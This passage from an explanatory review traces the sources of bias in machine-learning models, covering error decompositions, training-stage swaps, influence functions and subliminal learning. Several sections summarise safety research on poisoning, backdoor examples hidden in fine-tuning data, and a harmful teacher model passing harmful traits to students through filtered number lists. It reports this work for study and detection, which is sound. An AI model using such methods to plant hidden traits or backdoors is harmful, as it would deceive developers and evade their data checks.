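If the gap comes entirely from variance, the extra data cuts it from 0.07 to 0.007. If it comes entirely from noise, the data improves both groups' predictions a little, but the gap stays at 0.07. To reduce it, the builder needs new variables that are more informative about people in group B. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without such information can equalize expected losses only by adding statistical bias or variance. In the noise example, that could mean making group A's predictions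 as bad as group B's.

The division is less tidy for yes-or-no decisions that are scored only as right or wrong. If most training sets would produce a model that wrongly rejects a particular applicant, variation between training sets helps her, because some of the models will accept her. Variance is then subtracted from the total error instead of added to it. The weight on noise depends on how often the model agrees with the best possible decision, so changing the model can also change how much noise contributes to the error.

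Analysts cannot observe these components directly. They can estimate variance by retraining on different samples, but noise and statistical bias are hard to separate without further assumptions. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how the gap changes as the training set grows. In census data, their model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut this gap by 40%, but their extrapolation suggested that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

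That remainder may come partly from missing information. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-income women and 15.7% of high-income men. "Manager" covers many kinds of job, and Chen and colleagues suggest that finer categories could help.

The model wasn't reliably more accurate for larger groups. The researchers also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%. In a third dataset, of book reviews, the gap in error between male and female authors looked as if it would disappear with more reviews of books by the less represented gender.

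The method takes the target and labels as given, and Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis. If applied to the health-care algorithm, the method would have divided up the errors in predicting cost, even though cost was the wrong target.

### Swapping the last stage of training

Language models learn in stages, and a bias in the finished model could come from any of them. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of these stages by swapping them between models.

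They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. A model shows a framing effect, for instance, if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Most of the 32 don't involve treating groups or viewpoints differently, although stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group do, so the experiment is relevant here mainly for its method.

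The developers of the language models OLMo-7B and T5-11B published their training data, and each had fine-tuned its model on a different collection of instructions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned both models on both collections and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds. Comparing the resulting models can help show whether their biases come from the instructions or from pre-training, because models that share the source of the biases should resemble each other.

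The pre-trained model mattered more than the instructions. The researchers grouped the models by each and calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 for grouping by pre-trained model and 0.028 for grouping by instructions. Most of the OLMo and T5 models also kept their opposite tendencies on two biases after the researchers swapped their instructions. The overall pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

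A score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The researchers also used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and they cut one instruction collection from 15 million examples to 350,000. When they fine-tuned each model on its original instructions, the average bias scores of their versions correlated only moderately with those of the developers' versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. More extensive fine-tuning might have had a larger effect.

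"Pre-training" here also covers more than data. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, and the experiment swapped only the instructions. It therefore supports the conclusion that something before fine-tuning mattered most, but it doesn't identify what that was.

### Following bias through training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the earlier stages in more detail. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. These included checkpoints from models trained with 10 different seeds and from models trained on 25 different mixtures of data.

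The main tests, taken from the benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, use pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs for which the model rates the stereotyped version as more likely, so 50% means no overall tendency either way.

In a model with about a billion weights, the bias score rose most steeply within the first 7% of pre-training, around the time that general language ability was also improving quickly, and then stayed fairly stable through the later stages. The models' preferences also began to correlate with how often words appeared together in the training text. This suggests that a model picks up stereotypes while learning which words go together, although the correlation can't show that changing the text would change the bias.

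The ten models differed only in their seeds, so comparing them directly tests the effect of chance. Their overall scores on CrowS-Pairs differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19.44 points. An average over many categories is expected to vary less than a single category. Still, someone who trained one model and found a strong bias about appearance could easily blame the data for a result that another seed would have changed.

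Changing the data also had inconsistent effects. Removing Reddit text moved gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks' race scores moved in opposite directions. Whether Reddit increases racial bias therefore depends on which benchmark the investigator picks.

The effect of a change also depended on the rest of the data. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on data before and after a filter kept only the 10% of documents it rated highest. Filtering raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on another. Mixing two corpora also gave irregular results. Models trained on either corpus alone scored 60.97% and 61.92% on StereoSet, but a model trained on three parts of the second to one part of the first scored 63.49%.

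Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the comparison used only one seed per recipe. Across the ten seeds of a smaller model, the standard deviation was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Judged roughly against that variation, the filter's 3.70-point rise looks more convincing than its 1.85-point fall. Repeating each recipe with several seeds would show how much of the pattern is real.

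Yahia and colleagues also looked inside models before and after post-training. Using a form of activation patching, they disrupted the word naming the group, such as "Italy", then restored the model's original internal values one position at a time to see where the preference for the stereotype returned. It returned at much the same locations before and after post-training. Internal values copied from the earlier model into the later one restored the preference about as well as the later model's own values did.

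Post-training changed the strength of some preferences but left their underlying arrangement largely intact, which agrees with the results of Itzhak and colleagues. The preference for stereotypes about professions, for example, grew by 14.1% in one model and shrank by 8.9% in another. In the poisoning experiments of Graf and colleagues, however, chat training removed most of a planted preference for one company. Stereotypes may be harder to remove because they recur throughout the training text, whereas the planted claims made up at most 0.1% of it.

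The internal comparisons used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and no model in the study had more than 13 billion. The sentence tests also measure which wording a model assigns a higher probability, not how it responds to users. A chatbot might decline to call Italians lazy but still assign a higher probability to a sentence that does than to the alternative wording. The results are therefore good evidence that post-training leaves stereotyped associations in place, but weaker evidence that it fails to change how a chatbot treats people.

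### Whether bias is "a data problem"

In June 2020, AI researchers argued publicly about the sources of bias in PULSE, a system that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. It had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He added that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African, as The Gradient reported. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, objected to his focus on data alone.

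According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, LeCun later wrote that he had meant only that the bias in this case came from data, not that all bias does. PULSE's developers also blamed imbalanced data. After they retrained PULSE on more varied faces, its accuracy on race was between 79% and 90%, as The Batch reported in *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*. This result gives some support to LeCun's explanation, but other sources might explain the remaining errors.

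LeCun's Senegal example is a proposed intervention. It is a good reason to count the dataset as a source of the bias, but it doesn't show that the dataset is the only source. To show that, he would have to argue that no change to the rest of the system could alter the bias while the data stayed the same.

Hooker gives several examples of such changes. Developers often compress models by removing weights or storing them less precisely, so that the models run on cheaper hardware. Overall accuracy may barely change, but the added errors fall disproportionately on groups that are rare in the data. Some privacy methods limit how much any one training example can change the weights and then add random noise. These methods reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for people writing in African-American English. Stopping training early can also harm rare groups, because models tend to learn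 unusual examples late.

In each case, the group's rarity in the data is still part of the explanation. Hooker argues that the data and the design cause harm together, but that changing the design may be easier than fixing the data. To fix the data, developers would have to know in advance which traits matter and have reliable labels for them, which they rarely do in large collections of images or text. Even then, the model might use proxies for those traits.

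Other writers accept this point but draw different lessons from it. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* agrees that the choice of architecture, loss and training method matters, partly because a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to get in an unequal society. *Bias in the Machine?* argues that no technical fix is enough without attention to the social setting. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) compares biased data and biased programmers as explanations and concludes that both probably contribute.

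Some of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) describes repeated misunderstandings between AI researchers and scholars who study AI as a social phenomenon. If "the algorithm" means a general recipe for adjusting weights, people can reasonably call it racially neutral. If it means the finished hiring system, including the choice of data and target, then a bias in any part of that system is a bias in the algorithm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people use "algorithmic bias" for problems at every step, from framing the task to deploying the model.

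Hooker also worries that calling bias a data problem lets people who design models treat it as someone else's job. That is a fair concern about how people use the claim, but it isn't evidence about the sources of any particular bias. Calling the health-care algorithm's bias a data problem would identify only one of its sources. The cost records reflected unequal care, but the bias also came from the design, because someone chose to predict cost.

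### Why the sources have no unique percentage shares

The sources of a bias can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the state of another. When they do, there is usually no single correct answer to how much of the bias comes from the data and how much from the model.

Suppose an employer's hiring model has a gap of 12 percentage points between the selection rates of two groups. The employer trained it on a prejudiced recruiter's decisions and then compressed it. An analyst builds all four combinations, using several seeds for each, and finds these average gaps:

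| Prejudiced labels | Compressed | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 points |
| yes | no | 4 points |
| no | yes | 2 points |
| yes | yes | 12 points |

If an analyst starts from a model with neither problem and introduces the prejudiced labels first, they add 4 points and compression adds another 8, so the labels account for a third of the 12-point gap. If the analyst introduces compression first, it adds 2 points and the labels add the remaining 10, or 83% of the gap. Both calculations are correct, and the results give no reason to prefer either order.

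Working backwards from the current model doesn't solve the problem, because correcting the labels alone would remove 10 points of the 12-point gap and avoiding compression alone would remove 8, for a total of 18. The analyst could average each source's effect over the two orders, which gives 7 points to the labels and 5 to compression. These shares add up to the full gap, but the averaging rule is a convention, and neither share is the amount by which the gap would shrink if the employer fixed only that problem.

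If the effects didn't interact, the two problems together would produce a gap of 6 points, and the order wouldn't matter. The terms for squared loss add up in this way, but expressing each term as a percentage of the gap can still mislead when the terms have opposite signs. If noise raises group B's loss relative to group A's by 0.10 and variance lowers it by 0.03, the gap is 0.07 and noise accounts for 143% of it.

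Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems* goes further, using the example of Amazon's recruitment algorithm, which became known for its bias against women. It asks whether the problem lay in the choice of algorithm, the training data, the marginalisation of women in technology, or the belief that an algorithm could be fair, and concludes that people create such problems by "locating" them. That seems right about which source gets called *the* problem, since that depends partly on whom one wants to act. It is less convincing about the sources themselves, because whether a particular change would reduce the bias doesn't depend on how anyone describes the problem.

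So the employer would do better to ask how much each available change would reduce the gap on its own. Correcting the labels would cut it from 12 points to 2, and using the uncompressed model would cut it from 12 to 4. The employer can compare those reductions with the cost of relabelling old applications or paying for larger computers. After making one change, it needs to measure again, because once the labels are corrected, dropping compression would remove only 2 points instead of 8.

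## Tracing a bias to training data

An employer that relabels all 50,000 of its old applications can find out whether the labels contributed to a bias, but not which applications mattered most. Training data attribution means estimating how much particular examples contributed to a particular behaviour. If it worked well, the employer could correct a few hundred records instead of the whole dataset.

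### Retraining without an example

The most direct test is to retrain the model without one example, change nothing else, and measure the bias again. The difference in bias is that example's leave-one-out effect.

If the hiring model takes a minute to train, testing all 50,000 applications one at a time takes about 35 days on one computer, which is slow but possible. The same method is impractical for large language models. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages. Even if each training run took only a day, testing every passage would take a million years of computing.

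Some researchers instead remove random groups of examples, then fit a formula that predicts the model's behaviour from the examples it trained on. But Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even approximate tests of this kind require hundreds of retrained models.

Randomness in training makes the test even harder. A single application usually has a tiny effect on the bias, and a new random seed can easily have a larger one. Keeping the same seed doesn't fully solve the problem, because removing an application can change which others share later batches. The employer may have to average over many runs to measure the effect of one application.

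### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. Each example has an importance in training, normally 1, and removing the example reduces it to 0. The influence function gives the rate at which the bias would change if one example's importance changed very slightly. Assuming this rate stays constant down to 0 gives an estimate of the effect of removing the example.

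Write w for the model's weights, ℓᵢ for its loss on example i, and φ for the measured bias. The derivation has three steps:

1. Training ends at weights where the total loss is as low as it can get nearby, so the slopes of the total loss are all zero.
2. Raising example i's importance by a tiny amount δ adds δ∇ℓᵢ to those slopes, where ∇ℓᵢ lists the slopes of that example's loss. To bring the total back to zero, the weights have to move by −δH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes, and the inverse H⁻¹ converts a change in slopes into the movement of the weights that would produce it.
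3. The bias changes by its own slopes, ∇φ, multiplied by that movement.

Dividing by δ gives

influence of example i on the bias = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Removing the example lowers its importance by 1, so the predicted change in the bias is minus this number. The formula requires a measure of bias that varies smoothly with the model's weights. A selection rate jumps whenever an applicant crosses the cutoff, so an analyst would instead use a measure such as the difference between two groups' average scores.

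A simple example is a model with one weight that learns the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from the weight, so training settles on 5. The slope of the loss for the number 8 is 5 − 8 = −3. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so the Hessian is 4. If the quantity of interest is the average, its slope is 1, and the influence of the 8 is −1 × ¼ × (−3) = 0.75. The formula predicts that removing the 8 will change the average by −0.75. The actual change is −1, because the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4.

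The prediction is too small because removing the 8 also lowers the curvature from 4 to 3, and the formula holds the curvature fixed. With 1,000 numbers, the prediction would be too small by only a tenth of a percent of the true change. In a problem this simple, influence functions predict the effect of removing one example out of many very well.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The loss in the averaging example has a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss has many valleys. Removing an example early in training could send the run into a different valley, and the formula describes only the one where the original run ended. Training may also stop before it reaches the bottom, in which case the first step of the derivation is false.

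A neural network's Hessian may not have an inverse. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two weights, a + b. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the score, so the loss is flat in that direction, and calculating the inverse would mean dividing by zero. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that neural networks have flat directions like this, which leaves the classical influence function undefined.

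The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. This amounts to penalising any movement of the weights away from their trained values. The estimate then depends on the constant. In the averaging example, which doesn't need damping, adding 1 would raise the curvature to 5 and change the prediction from −0.75 to −0.6.

Model size is another obstacle. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, so analysts use an approximation. Kreer and colleagues note that the approximation causes errors that would remain even if it were fitted on unlimited data.

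Their own method avoids the Hessian. It makes many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the training loss low, and records the loss on example i and the bias each time. The estimate is

influence of example i on the bias = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

where the covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. If the bias tends to rise when the model fits an example better, the covariance is negative and the influence is positive. In the averaging example this gives 0.75 again, without anyone inverting anything.

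Kreer and colleagues report that this method predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best classical approximations. But it requires researchers to make additional choices, such as how far the random changes may move the weights, and they have no well-founded way to make them. In a 2026 conference presentation, Kreer and colleagues say the method is limited to about 50 million tokens of data and models of about 3 billion weights. Olmo 3's pre-training used up to 118,000 times as many tokens.

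Neither method solves the problem of groups. A bias rarely comes from one record, so an analyst would like to add up the influence of, say, every decision by one recruiter. The averaging example shows how badly this can go:

| Numbers removed | Predicted change in the average | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 6 and 8 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The predicted effect of removing the pair is half the true value. Retraining without each number separately and adding the two effects also gives the wrong total, −1.33, because the effect of removing one number depends on which others are still there.

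### When two sources each suffice

Redundancy is a more serious version of the same problem. Suppose a model shows a bias of 0.10, and two sets of documents in its training data contain the same stereotype, either of which is enough to produce the whole bias.

| Training data includes | Bias |
|---|---|
| neither set | 0 |
| set A only | 0.10 |
| set B only | 0.10 |
| both sets | 0.10 |

If two sets of training examples, A and B, can each produce a bias on their own, removing only one leaves the bias unchanged, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. An analyst who tested each set separately might conclude that the bias didn't come from the data at all. An influence function would probably give the same misleading result, since it estimates the same quantity.

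Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this result. They average a source's effect over every possible order of adding the sources, as in the earlier example of labels and compression. Whichever of sets A and B comes first adds 0.10 and the other adds nothing, so each set's Shapley value is 0.05.

The numbers 0, 0.05 and 0.10 are all correct, but they measure different things. The leave-one-out effect, 0, is how much the bias would change if a developer deleted set A and kept everything else. The 0.10 is how much bias set A could have produced alone. The Shapley value, 0.05, divides the total bias between the sources by a consistent rule, which could be useful for dividing the cost of a repair between two data suppliers.

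However, the result depends on how the analyst divides the data. If someone adds a copy of set B under a new name, any one of three sources is enough to produce the bias, and set A's share falls from 0.05 to 0.033 even though set A is unchanged.

Exact Shapley values take even more computing than leave-one-out tests because analysts must measure the bias for every combination of sources, and twenty sources have about a million combinations. Analysts can sample the combinations instead, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls both approaches infeasible for large language models because of the retraining they require.

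Real training data seems to contain a lot of redundancy. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) looked for the examples that taught networks the concepts in their hidden layers and found that no small subset was critical. The networks still learned a concept when trained without the examples that seemed to matter most. The same may well be true of a common stereotype, because people repeat it in so many places. Even an accurate list of the ten documents that most influenced such a bias could be nearly useless for correcting it.

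### Searching a whole pre-training corpus

Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, can search all of their 8-billion-weight model's training data, about 160 billion tokens of web text. For each passage, it calculates the slopes of the model's loss with respect to its weights, scales down those that tend to be large for every passage, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It does the same for a question and its answer, then ranks passages by how closely the two sets of numbers point in the same direction. If they point the same way, training on the passage should make the answer more likely.

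The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search method that doesn't use the model. BM25 put at least one passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

TrackStar was better than keyword search at finding passages that affect the model. To measure this, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average rise was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's top ten passages and 0.83 for keyword search. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

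The text that most affects a model's answer is often different from the text that best supports it. When the model correctly said that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the passage ranked most influential was about a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing from associations between names and nationalities. A hiring model could use names as a proxy in a similar way, and someone who searched its training data only for openly prejudiced statements would miss the source of the bias.

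Other results looked like noise. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. The extra training step is also a weak substitute for retraining. It measures how a passage changes a finished model, but an investigator wants to know how the passage affected the model during the original run, when it may have learned the same thing from thousands of other passages.

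Tracing methods that work on small collections of training data can fail on large ones. An earlier method, TRAK, scored 0.401 out of 1 at ranking the right sentences among about 300 candidates per fact, but 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates.

Storage also limits how much training data TrackStar can cover. The compressed slopes for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes, and at the same rate Olmo 3's pre-training data would need about 3,200 terabytes. Building attribution into a model from the start may take fewer resources. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that retrieval in a model designed this way is roughly 500 times faster than with influence functions. But it does not claim to estimate causal influence at the scale of current pre-training, which uses trillions of tokens.

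### Finding toxic and biased examples

Attribution is more practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, includes a task on filtering toxic and biased data. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and used each attribution method to rank the training examples by their contribution to unsafe answers.

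In a harder version, some of the harmless conversations were refusals of unsafe requests. These resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style, but developers include them to make a model safer. The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every harmless one, and a random order would score less than 0.01.

| Method | Score without refusals | Score with refusals |
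|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal values | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of slopes | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, which adjusts the slopes for the training procedure | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard, a classifier that only reads the text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods wrongly flagged many of the refusals. A developer who deleted everything they flagged could remove the examples that were keeping the model safe. WildGuard was hardly affected, probably because it judges whether an answer is harmful instead of whether it resembles a harmful one.

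Attribution can still be useful for filtering. When Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, it became safer. In another task, they replaced names in the training documents, for example Microsoft with Google, so that keyword search had less to match. For the same 8-billion-weight model, ranking documents by the similarity of slopes then placed 62.6% of the relevant ones in the top 50, compared with 31.3% for keyword search.

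The unsafe examples came from collections of toxic chats and harmful requests, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence about a systematic difference between groups. A toxic message is often recognisable on its own, but a prejudiced rejection in a hiring dataset may look exactly like a fair one, in which case a text classifier would have nothing to detect.

Li and colleagues got nearly perfect results with a different method. They planted harmful examples in fine-tuning data, then searched for them by comparing the model's internal values and the changes to those values needed to produce the answer. On Llama 2, 99.6% of the top ten results were planted examples, compared with 0.1% for a standard influence function. The method did equally well at finding backdoor examples. But the rest of the data consisted of ordinary instructions, without refusals or other text resembling the planted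 examples, and the DATE-LM results give good reason to expect lower scores on messier data.

Most of these methods start from a single answer, so they may pick up its incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. An ordinary influence function pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief.

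Concept Influence replaces the single answer with a direction in the model's internal values that represents a general trait, such as being "evil", and estimates which training examples pushed the model in that direction. To test it, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful examples, then removed the examples with the highest estimated influence and trained again. This reduced the trait more reliably than filtering with ordinary influence functions did.

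A model trained on the full dataset of insecure code had an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential examples gave scores about ten times as high. So a small share of a fine-tuning set can sometimes cause most of the effect, unlike with the redundant concepts described earlier.

Simpler versions of the method only check how closely each example matches the direction, without calculating its effect on the weights. The simplest took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,170 seconds for full Concept Influence. It was also used to select 5% of a real dataset of conversations. A model trained on that sample followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. Kowal and colleagues found that the simpler versions were less reliable when the harmful training data was very different from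 the test questions. On a dataset of mathematical mistakes, the simplest version sometimes failed completely.

A developer could in principle define a direction for a stereotype and search for its sources in the same way. But Kowal and colleagues tested only "evil" and sycophancy, and the developer would have to know which stereotype to look for.

### Choosing a method to suit a claim

An investigator could get a different list of examples depending on which of these methods they use. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, using 1,000 training documents for each model. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal values, separate models that represent the meaning of text, and word overlap.

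Methods from different families agreed poorly. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, the only pairings above 65% were between methods based on shared words and methods based on the meaning of text. Even within a family, the rankings of all 1,000 documents often differed a lot.

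The comparison measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show which family is right. The families may measure different things, as leave-one-out effects and Shapley values do. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even when the others give negative results.

Suppose a chatbot repeats a stereotype, and critics blame text that the developer bought from a particular supplier. The developer could run 12 attribution methods and publish only the result that ranks the supplier's text lowest, and every number in the report would still be correct. To prevent this, an investigator could name the method before seeing any results, or require results from several families of methods. Retraining without the disputed text would provide stronger evidence than either, if the developer can afford it.

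### Subliminal learning

So far, the difficulty has been finding the training examples responsible for a bias. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes a case where finding them explains very little. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

Their main experiment starts with two copies of the same language model. The researchers tell one copy, the teacher, that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers, with replies such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discards any reply that isn't just numbers in the required format. The researchers fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

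Student models built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time. None of the students had seen any mention of owls or trees during this training.

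The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems, and it extended beyond harmless preferences. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, describes a teacher that earlier training had made broadly harmful. Its students also began giving harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

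To check whether the filter had missed some hidden reference to owls, the researchers read many of the examples and asked language models to identify the trait from the data. Neither method reliably detected it.

The strongest evidence against a hidden reference is that the effect depends on which model the student started from. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model, but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained a code for "owl" that any reader could learn, both groups should have picked it up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

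### The theorem and its limits

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. On some input, let s be the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about s · d. One small training step to match the teacher's output, with squared loss and step size η, moves the student's weights by

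student's change = η (s · d) s

Multiplying this by d shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

d · (student's change) = η (s · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If their outputs differ at all, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with the same two weights, and the teacher's weights then rise by 3 and 1. On a question about numbers, the output is the sum of the weights, so the teacher's output is 4 higher than the student's. Training the student on the teacher's output with a step size of 0.1 raises each of the student's weights by 0.4. If the student's preference for owls depends only on the first weight, it also rises by 0.4, although the question had nothing to do with owls.

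A student that started with different weights from the teacher's would already have different outputs and slopes, so training it to match the teacher's numbers would move its weights in a direction with no particular connection to the teacher's preference for owls.

The theorem guarantees less than the experiments found. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only to the first training step near the shared starting point. Over a full training run, the student may learn to match the teacher's visible outputs while its weights drift in directions that don't affect the hidden trait.

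A student can also move towards the teacher overall without acquiring all of its traits. In the two-weight example, suppose a different preference equals the first weight minus twice the second. The teacher's preference has risen by 1, but the student's has fallen by 0.4. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the researchers only gave the teacher an instruction and didn't change its weights.

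*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a student model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers written by its teacher. Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal values. The vector makes the teacher favour the animal and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to imitate those numbers learns a similar vector, and so acquires the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared.

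This also fits the failure to pass a preference between different models. The vector affects number choices in a way peculiar to one model's internals, so another model can't recover the same preference from the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested the idea in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas noise should have weakened it if the numbers were related to the animals by meaning.

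### How common the effect may be

Subliminal learning may be rarer in practice than the original results suggest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning.

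The effect also depended on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, students named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the questions came with the same standing instructions as the training data, but in 12.9% without them. The original model's rate was 8.9%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results also depend on LoRA.

Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got the same model to name the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and tuned the training settings for each model, which may explain the difference. One failed attempt therefore doesn't prove that a model is immune.

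Most of the traits in these experiments were simple, and none of the studies tested whether a teacher passes on a bias against a group of people. Such a transfer seems plausible, since broadly harmful behaviour transferred. But Blank and colleagues found that a preference transferred only if a steering vector could produce it, and nobody has shown which social biases meet that condition.

### Why reading the data fails

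In the owl experiment, the number lists are a source of the preference by the definition used here, because replacing them with lists from an ordinary teacher removes the preference. Yet someone who read every list would find nothing objectionable. The lists contain no keyword to search for, and a toxicity classifier would pass them all.

Methods that use the model's gradients have a better chance of tracing a bias. Hadley and Gultepe found that when they biased the teacher with a steering vector, the average gradients for its number lists partly aligned with that vector. But this requires white-box access to the right starting model and some idea of which vector to compare. They also point out that even a correct trace would leave the relation between the data and the behaviour unclear. An investigator who learned that a list beginning 285, 574 had made a model favour owls could not judge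 whether the next list was safe.

Knowing where training data came from is more useful here than examining its content. If a developer's records show that a chatbot with a known bias wrote part of the training set, and that the new model started from the same weights as that chatbot, an investigator has reason to suspect that part, however harmless it looks. The *Nature* study likewise concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from. Outsiders usually can't do this because few developers disclose their training data.

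An investigator who has the starting model and the suspect data can go back to retraining, which is practical for a small fine-tuning set. They can use the developer's settings and instructions to train one copy on the suspect lists and another on lists from an ordinary teacher, then compare the two. They still have to guess which bias to test for, because nothing in the lists suggests asking about owls.

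## Tracing a bias to parts of the model

An investigator who can't find the training examples behind a bias can instead study the trained model, first the inputs it uses, then its internal values. This doesn't require retraining the model. But a bias often depends on many inputs and parts of the model at once, and finding those parts doesn't explain how the bias got there.

### Why deleting the protected trait isn't enough

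An employer worried about discrimination might delete each applicant's group from the data. Suppose past recruiters invited 70% of group A and 30% of group B to interview, wherever the applicants lived. The employer trains a model to predict those decisions from postcodes alone, and the model selects anyone whose estimated chance of an invitation is above 50%.

| Postcode | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Past invitations | Model's decision |
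|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 62 of 100 | select |
| South | 20 | 80 | 38 of 100 | reject |

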